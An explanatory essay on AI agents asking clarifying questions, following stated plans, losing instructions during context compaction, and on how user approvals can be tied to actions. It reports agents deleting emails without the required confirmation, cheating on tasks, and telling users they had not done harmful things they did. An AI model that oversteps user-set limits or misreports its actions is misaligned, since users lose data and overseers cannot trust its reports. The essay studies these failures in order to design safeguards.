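If an agent asks a good question and gets an answer, it usually does better. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from the instructions for long tasks that agents could mostly complete. The agent could question a second language model, which played the user and supplied only the deleted details. In one set of tasks that required many different tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 38.7% of the tasks with two details missing when it could not ask questions, and 80.6% when it could. The other four models gained between 27 and 37 percentage points. Each model had three attempts at a task and needed only one success, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

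Agents did not need to ask about every gap, because they reliably worked out some missing details themselves. Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out, because an agent that reads "the file" tends to pick a file and carry on, whereas one that finds no mention of a file may realize it needs to ask. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, and the Gemini models asked too few.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied how many questions are enough, using reports of real software bugs from which they had removed information. Before an agent began the repair, a separate model wrote questions about the report, and GPT-5, playing the user, answered them from the full version. They also trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about what most affects success and what a user could plausibly know.

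| Who asked the questions | Average number | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The test used 250 bugs, so CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 was three bugs and could easily be chance. Its matching GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions is more convincing. CLARITI also made up three quarters of the difference in performance between incomplete and full bug reports.

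Asking more questions did not reliably help. In a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, success levelled off and sometimes fell as the number of questions rose, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. For example, a user can paste in an error message but probably can't describe the order in which a program's internal components run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the part of the training that rewarded answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Even with the full training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had answers in the complete report.

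In that experiment, the report was always incomplete, but in ordinary use the agent also has to decide whether to ask. An earlier study by the same group, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), found that agents fixed more bugs when they could talk to the user, but had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones.

Other researchers have tried to teach models which questions are worth asking. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much its answer tells the model about what the user wants. During training, they know the user's true goal, so they can calculate

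reward = log *P*(goal, given the conversation, the question and the answer) − log *P*(goal, given the conversation alone),

averaged over the length of the goal. *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the goal. If the answer makes the true goal more probable, the reward is positive. Staying silent earns zero, so the model learns to ask only when it expects the answer to help.

They tested the method on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One agent completed 15.4% of the tasks without questions, 14.9% when an untrained model asked questions on its behalf, and 17.8% when the trained model did. Training also cut how often the questioner stepped in, from an average of 4.2 times per task to 1.3. When the team instead trained the questioner on another model's assessments of its questions, success fell to 13.2%, so a question that another model rates well isn't necessarily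 useful. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task. These gains come from 165 test tasks and are much smaller than those in *LHAW*, where the researchers had deleted details that agents needed.

Agents may also get better at asking for clarification without any training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent rates both its confidence in its next action and how incomplete it thinks the request is at each step. If the second rating passes a threshold, the agent asks the user. The ratings are separate because an agent can be unsure of an action for reasons the user can't help with, such as having many similar products to choose from. On simulated household tasks, half of them with details missing, this method raised the score for asking at the right times by 73% over a single confidence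 rating, averaged across five models.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, had less success with prompting alone. Their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Both findings can be true because Matsnev measured whether agents asked on the right tasks, not what they learned from the answers. Li and colleagues train when to ask and what to ask with separate rewards, one for asking only when the query is ambiguous and one for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely.

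In most of these experiments, a language model played the user. It replied whenever the agent asked a question, and either gave an answer or said it didn't have one. Real users may be slow, impatient or inconsistent. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated user behavior that made agents fail at tasks that were still possible to complete. GPT-5.4's scores fell in all 12 settings, by between 5.8 and 33.7 percentage points. The search was for the worst cases, so an average user would probably lower the scores less. Still, the gains from asking are likely to be smaller with people than with a cooperative simulation.

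### Experiments with plans

By reading an agent's plan, a user can catch steps in the wrong order as well as wrong details. The agents that cancelled a flight before arranging the new booking would have listed the cancellation first, and a user who read the plan could have told them to find a new seat before cancelling. The armed forces use back-briefs for the same reason.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent that planned the steps of a task and then carried them out. There were six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card, and the researchers varied how much people took part in the planning and the execution. The results were good when the plan was good and people stayed involved while the agent carried it out. But plausible-looking plans easily led people to misjudge how much they could trust the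 agent.

Every agent in that study planned first, so the study can't show how people would have done without a plan. It does suggest that approval at the start is not enough. An agent that writes its plan before searching the reservations doesn't yet know there are two, so it would need to stop again when it found the second. A plan also protects people only if they read it before approving it.

Writing more down beforehand can also make the work worse. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, report that one of their earlier procedures led agents to write a specification before changing any code, which lowered the share of software problems they solved. The agents made larger changes, and larger changes succeeded less often. This finding deserves less weight than their main experiment because they mention it as their reason for trying a different design. Nobody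 corrected the specifications, and a user who struck out the unnecessary parts might have got the benefit without the harm.

In the main experiment, the goal was for agents to make the smallest change that fixed a bug. In the largest run, with 191 bugs, agents fixed 50.3% whether or not they were advised to do this. When a program checked each finished change and sent oversized ones back, up to four times, agents fixed 67.0%. A simpler version of this check, scored separately, raised the success rate from 49.2% to 59.7%.

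The advice did help one weak model, which fixed 9.1% of bugs without it and 19.2% with it. For stronger models, checking the result worked better than adding to the instruction. Checking the result suits software repair, where an agent can discard a bad change and try again before anyone uses it, but it would not have saved Sophia Silva's seat.

### Experiments with restatements

An agent's restatement of an instruction is the closest thing to a readback, but none of these experiments has a person read one and then confirm or correct it. So they can't show how many misunderstandings a restatement would reveal, whether users would notice them, or whether agents would take fewer wrong actions as a result.

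Some researchers have had models restate a request without anyone checking the restatement. In *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), Yihe Deng and colleagues asked models to reword and expand a question before answering it, which improved their answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias gave models the same prompt twice in a row, which improved accuracy when the models answered without working through the problem first. Unlike the students who had to repeat directions from memory, a model can still refer to the original text after restating it.

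These gains come from the model making better use of the words it already has. Rewording adds no information about which Sophia Silva the user means. If the agent misreads the request while rewording it, nobody corrects the new version, and the agent may follow it instead of the original.

The closest evidence on stated assumptions comes from tasks in which the user, rather than the agent, stated the assumption. In another set of tasks, Zhao and colleagues had users ask agents to delete a folder or close an account that was not empty. When the user said nothing about the contents, 27 agents went ahead in 67% of runs, even though the record showed that something was there. They went ahead in only 28% when the user added "It is empty" or a similar false statement, which gave them a specific claim to check against the record.

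The same approach backfired with the two reservations. When the user added, "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva," and the search showed one record but a count of two, 18 earlier agents acted more often, in 78% of runs instead of 65%. They seem to have taken the user's word for it, and they were no more likely to open the second record. So stating an assumption helps only if the listener compares it with something. This suggests that an agent's restatement would be more useful if it included "the only Sophia Silva, on FR-5113" instead of her name alone, provided the user knows enough to object.

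### When a question is worth asking

Every question interrupts someone, and the work may stop until they reply. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. They argue that an ideal agent asks when the value of the information outweighs this harm. A short calculation is a practical way to apply that idea.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misread the instruction, *L* the loss if it acts on the misreading, *e* the share of such misreadings that the question would fix, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Without a question, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the user pays *c* and still bears the misreadings that the question fails to fix, for a total of *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Asking is therefore the cheaper choice when

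*p* × *L* × *e* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 5% chance of cancelling the wrong flight, that a replacement ticket would cost $400, and that asking the user first would prevent 60% of such mistakes. Asking is then worth 5% × $400 × 0.6 = $12, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs the user $2 of her time. If the airline would reinstate the ticket for $10, asking is worth only 30 cents, and the agent should go ahead without it. Asking and going ahead cost the same when the loss is about $67.

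By the same rule, extra questions soon stop being worth asking. The first question cuts the chance of a mistake from 5% to 2%. A second question that would fix half of the remaining mistakes is worth $4, still more than the interruption costs. A third that would fix half of what is left is worth $2, so it only breaks even. If the user can't answer a question, *e* is zero and any interruption to ask it is a waste.

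The agent has to estimate these quantities, and the experiments suggest that it often does so badly. An overconfident agent that puts *p* at 0.5% instead of 5% would value the first question at $1.20 and not ask. Agents also seem to pay little attention to *L*. Those that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as readily when a mistake would spread as when it would stay contained. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that agents correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report, although a wrong report is usually easier to correct. A company that uses agents could set *L* itself, for example by requiring a question before any payment over a certain amount.

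An agent should also check the available records before asking the user. Opening FR-5832 takes a moment, doesn't interrupt anyone, and might show that the second reservation is for a trip that ended last year. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the agent ask the user only when looking up a record can't settle the question.

Making an action reversible lowers *L*, so the agent can reasonably ask less often, but only if it tells the user what it assumed. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 13 earlier agents by adding a tool that restored whatever the agent had cancelled or deleted. Agents that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted on one record even though the count was two, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs, so in the remaining runs the user had no reason to undo anything.

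## What would make an AI agent's confirmation dependable?

Suppose Sophia Silva's travel manager reads the agent's plan and approves it. Her approval protects her only if the agent then follows the plan. It protects her less if she just skimmed the plan, or if the software treats her approval as permission for a different action. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, that agent also has to be told what she wants.

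### Stated plans and actual steps

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents carry out their own plans. Each agent wrote a plan, then worked through the task one step at a time with the plan visible. Afterwards, a program looked for the planned steps among the agent's actions. A run passed if every step the program could look for appeared in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. The ranges below cover three models.

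| Tasks | All plans followed | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 4–11% |
| Repairing software | 12–25% | 13–26% | 0–4% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 5–33% |

Some of the tests included few plans of more than ten steps, so the figures in the last column are rough. Still, agents followed long plans less often in every kind of task.

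The test is strict. An agent fails even if it sensibly skips an unnecessary step, such as going to the second page of results after finding the flight on the first. The models were also fairly small, with openly available weights, so the strongest commercial models may do better. Even so, a user who approves a ten-step plan from an agent like these shouldn't expect it to follow all ten steps.

Some agents depart from a plan because they can't carry it out. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), researchers gave a web agent plans written by people, and it completed 38.5% of them. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. Having the agent restate the plan can't reveal this kind of failure in advance, just as a readback can't reveal that a breaker will jam.

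Oota and colleagues had software impose the structure of the plan instead of leaving it to the agent. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The best setup for the chores carried out several plans and kept the most promising result, so part of that gain may come from the extra attempts. An agent cancelling a real reservation can't carry out several plans and then choose the best result.

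### Instructions lost along the way

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages without confirming. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real one was much larger.

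The size mattered because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called context compaction. According to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction at that point. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds were deleted. All of these accounts rest on Yue's own posts.

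Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open-weight model. The agent had to look through an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation was long enough, the software summarized it. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on but did not authorize any deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
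|---|---|
| Before the summary | 0 of 100 |
| After the summary | 30 of 100 |
| After the summary, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions came from 20 random starting points, each combined with five ways of saying "continue", so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent trials. Restating the instruction more than halved the violations but did not eliminate them.

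Newer models lose instructions in the same way. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not going online. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

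Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the features that users had asked for, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can reread its own files to see what it is building, but an instruction like "Don't touch the billing code" may appear only in the conversation.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In the program-building runs, the agents that cheated started before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why they began. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing a rule matters, because the same agent deleted nothing while it still had the full conversation.

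### Confirming again, and reporting back

Anderson's train crews carried their orders on paper so they did not have to rely on memory. Wang and colleagues propose a similar written record for agents. A small model reads each message from the user and copies any lasting restriction into a separate register, which the software attaches to every summary. In their tests, this preserved more than 90% of restrictions, compared with 1% to 12% in the summaries alone. Agents then made the permitted choice 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing because most of these tests offered two options. However, choosing correctly on a test question is easier than behaving correctly during a long job.

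The agent should confirm again just before any step that would be hard to reverse. The travel manager may have approved the plan at ten o'clock, but by noon the agent may be working from a summary of an earlier summary of her instructions. The second confirmation should show her original words next to the action the agent is about to take, because a confirmation written from the agent's summary may include an instruction she never gave.

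The rule requiring this confirmation has to be kept outside the conversation, because the agent lost Yue's instruction to confirm. In *A2H*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol in which developers list the actions that need approval, such as deleting a database or transferring money. When an agent attempts one, the software suspends it until a person answers. An email program with such a rule would have held back the first deletion in Yue's inbox, whatever the summary contained.

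Once the step is done, the user needs a report like the nurse's "ketamine, one hundred, given IM". This report should come from the records of the system that carried out the action, such as the airline's list of cancelled reservations, because an agent's own account isn't reliable enough. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents sometimes did the harmful thing and then told the user that they had not.

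### Approval without reading

The rate at which users approve an agent's requests is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of whether they read them. If four of an agent's 200 requests are wrong, a user who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and one who rejects only the wrong ones has a rate of 98%. The share of wrong requests that users reject would be a better measure. A company could estimate it by planting a few harmless wrong requests among the real ones.

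Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, measured something close to this in 20 people who used AI agents at least weekly. In each session, a participant watched an agent do an office task and then judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers chose only runs that contained a mistake. Participants always had the chat, a list of the agent's progress and the finished output, and in half of the sessions they also had a diagram of the agent's steps.

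| Mistake | Judged correctly, chat only | Judged correctly, with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a job applicant's fictional home town as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request mixed up which articles should go where | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out one of three lists | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

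In the second and third rows, the agent correctly followed a request that was itself wrong. Missing such a mistake is the office equivalent of a Type II hearback error. Participants caught the mistake in five of 12 sessions without the diagram and ten of 11 with it. One of them noticed that the diagram had two branches where there should have been three. The diagram helped less with the agent's own mistakes, because a wrong fact about one applicant doesn't change the diagram's shape. Participants caught those mistakes in two of 11 sessions without the diagram and five of 12 with it.

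One participant who accepted bad work said they had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, and assumed the job had gone well. Another said they hadn't checked the final sheet because it was long. People who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, did so in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so the second group may have been more careful to begin with.

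The study was small, and someone who rejected every run would have had a perfect score, so it can't show whether the diagram also makes people reject good work. Participants were also reviewing finished tasks, and a user asked to approve a plan in the middle of work may read it less carefully than a study volunteer.

### Fewer and shorter requests

One remedy is to interrupt people less, so that they have more attention for each request. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using desktop programs and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps, so an alert at every error would have been unnecessary about half the time. On one set of web tasks, however, the agents corrected only 66 of 201 errors.

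Waiting makes sense if the agent has typed a city into the wrong box, but not if it is about to delete the only copy of a file. The remaining confirmation requests should therefore be for actions that are harmful if mistaken and hard to undo.

Under Liang and colleagues' protocol, an agent contacts a person when it has low confidence in its next step, when an action is on a list written by the developers, or when it gets stuck. The list is the most dependable trigger, because agents are often poor judges of their own uncertainty. The protocol also separates notices, which don't stop the work, from requests for permission, choices between options and requests for missing information. Each message has a one-line summary, the details and a set of buttons.

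In one example, an agent repairing an online checkout service finds two configuration files and can't tell which one is in use. It asks an engineer, who sees one button for the production version and one for the test version. Before restarting the service, the agent shows him the changes and again waits for his response. The example illustrates the design but isn't an experiment, so it doesn't show how carefully real engineers would read such messages.

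The two buttons in that example are probably a better check than a single "Approve". An engineer can press "Approve" out of habit without reading the message, much as a pilot can answer "roger", but he needs some idea of the question to choose between two files. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, goes further and makes users type a repository's name before they delete it. This is a readback with the roles reversed, since the person repeats the target to the machine. It has the same weakness as the written replies Anderson distrusted, because people can copy a name without thinking.

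Shorter displays can leave out critical details. In the job-screening task, a summary with only names and verdicts would have left out the applicant's fictional town, the one detail that mattered. Someone has to decide in advance which details are critical for each kind of task, as the Milwaukee group did for drug orders.

### Tying the approval to the action

Even a user who reads carefully can approve one thing and get another if nothing connects the approval to the action. The European Commission's rules on strong customer authentication address this problem for online payments. Since September 2019, they have required a bank to show the customer the amount and the payee before she approves a payment. Her approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The rules call this dynamic linking.

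The rules leave the method to the bank. One way is to calculate

code = *F*(secret key, amount, payee, payment number),

where *F* is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. When the payment arrives, the bank repeats the calculation with the amount and payee it has received. If either has changed, the two codes differ and the bank refuses the payment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an office printer, and it finds the Brightwell 300 for €240 at a shop called Nordlys. Her banking app displays "€240.00 to Nordlys" and she approves the payment with her fingerprint. The agent can't use that approval to spend €265 or pay another shop. It could still order a different printer at the same price, because the code contains nothing about the goods.

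The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with payment companies and retailers, covers the goods as well. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records, so anyone can detect a later change. In this purchase, Nordlys draws up and signs a cart that lists the model, the price and the delivery terms. The user sees the cart on her phone and signs it too, which creates a cart mandate. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part. Anyone handling the order can compare it with the cart she signed.

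| What the agent tries to buy after her approval | Code for amount and payee | Signed cart |
|---|---|---|
| The Brightwell 300 from Nordlys for €240 | Goes through | Goes through |
| The same printer for €265 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same printer from another shop for €240 | Blocked | Blocked |
| A different printer from Nordlys for €240 | Goes through | Blocked |
| The Brightwell 300, which doesn't fit her ink cartridges | Goes through | Goes through |

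No signature can prevent the error in the last row, because she approved the wrong printer and the checks ensure that she gets what she approved.

The protocol also allows purchases when the user is away. She signs an intent mandate beforehand, for example to buy a laser printer by Friday for no more than €250. The agent describes her request in ordinary language and she confirms it, so the mandate contains a kind of readback. But she doesn't see the particular printer before the agent buys it, and the agent decides everything her limits leave open, so a vague mandate protects her about as much as a vague instruction would.

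Software can apply the same idea to actions other than payments by storing the exact action the user approved and comparing it with what the agent tries to do. When a user has approved a list of files for deletion, the storage system should proceed only if every file the agent is about to delete is on that list. It should also check that none of those files has changed since the approval, because a colleague may have added a week's work to one of them.

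Liang and colleagues' example lacks this link. The agent receives only a request number, the person's identity and the word "approved", without the command or the file. Such a reply is safe only if some other part of the system has stored the command under that number and will run nothing else. Then an agent that had lost the instruction, misread it or changed its plan still could not act outside the approval.

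### When one agent instructs another

Many systems now divide a task among several agents, so an agent can be a requester too. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the usual starting point for how this goes wrong, Cemri and colleagues (2025) closely read about 150 records of agents working in teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. Roughly a third of the failures they counted were breakdowns between agents, such as going ahead without asking for clarification, withholding information another agent needed, or ignoring what another agent had said. The study shows that these failures are common in such teams, but it didn't test whether readback would prevent them, and the models it examined are now old.

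*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies teams in which one agent plans and another acts, and reports that the two often read the situation differently. The planner might tell the actor to take a key from a drawer that the actor can see is locked. In about half of the task and set-up combinations that produced failures, most failures involved such a mismatch, with no sign that the actor had disregarded its instructions. When the researchers supplied reliable facts about the situation, there were fewer mismatches and the teams succeeded more often.

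An actor that repeated "take the key from the drawer" would hide this kind of mismatch. If it instead replied "the drawer is locked, so I can't take the key yet", the planner could change the plan. A confirmation between agents should therefore include both the next step and the facts it depends on.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, tested communication and checking separately. Two agents at a simulated table had to put objects into the right bins. Each had only some of the clues and could reach only some of the bins. In different versions of the game, the agents could offer clues, ask for them, do both or do neither. Asking generally worked better than offering, because an agent that volunteers clues often picks ones its partner doesn't need. Pairs did worse when the two agents had different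 abilities to communicate.

The researchers then added a program that checked each proposed move against the rules of the game, the earlier messages and the clues the agent already had. The agent proposed four moves, and the program accepted the first valid one. With agents that could both ask and offer, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 51% to 80%, and a small Llama model's rose from 30% to 70%. Success rates also rose in the other versions of the game. However, the program did some of the agents' reasoning for them, because it could combine clues to work out new ones. Most real tasks also lack a complete set of rules to check against.

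Some agents that couldn't communicate still won more than 80% of their games, apparently by memorizing common patterns of moves. People who played with non-communicating agents found them more confusing than agents that could ask and offer. Two agents can finish a task together without understanding each other, and they may fail when the familiar pattern no longer fits.

This experiment didn't test having one agent read an instruction back to another. Such a readback would take little effort, and agents don't get bored by repetition. But two agents built on the same model may misread an instruction in the same way. If both take "old drafts" to mean anything from before July when the user meant last year's, the second will read back the wrong meaning and the first will confirm it. A program that compares the action with what the user approved doesn't rely on the model's interpretation.

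Restrictions can also be lost as agents pass a task along. If each of three transfers preserves "keep anything for the Harbour campaign" 90% of the time, and nothing restores it, the last agent receives it only 73% of the time. To hold every agent to the limits the user approved, each should pass on the user's own words with the approved list, and no agent should be able to give another more authority than it has itself.

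### A specimen confirmation

The example below is an untested proposal. A user has written, "Delete the old campaign drafts, but keep anything for Harbour." The agent has searched the folder but hasn't changed anything yet.

| Part | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| **Targets** | 14 files in Marketing/Drafts, all last changed before 1 July. A link opens the full list. |
| **Exclusions** | Three files with "Harbour" in the name. Also "Launch plan v2", which mentions Harbour only in the text. |
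| **Limits of authority** | These 14 files only, until 5 p.m. today. No new or changed files, and no emptying of the bin. Any other agent that helps has the same limits. |
| **What cannot be undone** | Two files are on a drive that has no bin: "Budget notes" and "Photo list". The other 12 can be restored for 30 days. |
| **Choices** | Delete all 14 · Delete only the 12 that can be restored · Change the list · Cancel |

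The first line shows the agent's guess about what "old" means, and the second shows how it interpreted "anything for Harbour". The message names the two files that would be permanently lost, because a hurried user most needs to notice those. The other files are behind a link to keep the message short. The choices include a safe option that still gets most of the work done, and there is no plain "OK" for her to press out of habit.

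The agent has to look inside the folder before it can write this confirmation. When a user wrongly called a folder empty, the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested stopped about as often after seeing a count of its contents as after seeing a list. But a user deciding what to delete permanently needs the names of the items.

The storage system keeps the approved list and blocks the deletion of any file not on it, even if the agent no longer has the conversation. If she chooses the safe option, the final report comes from the storage system's log: "12 files moved to the bin at 3:42 p.m. 'Budget notes' and 'Photo list' not deleted. Restore by 6 November."
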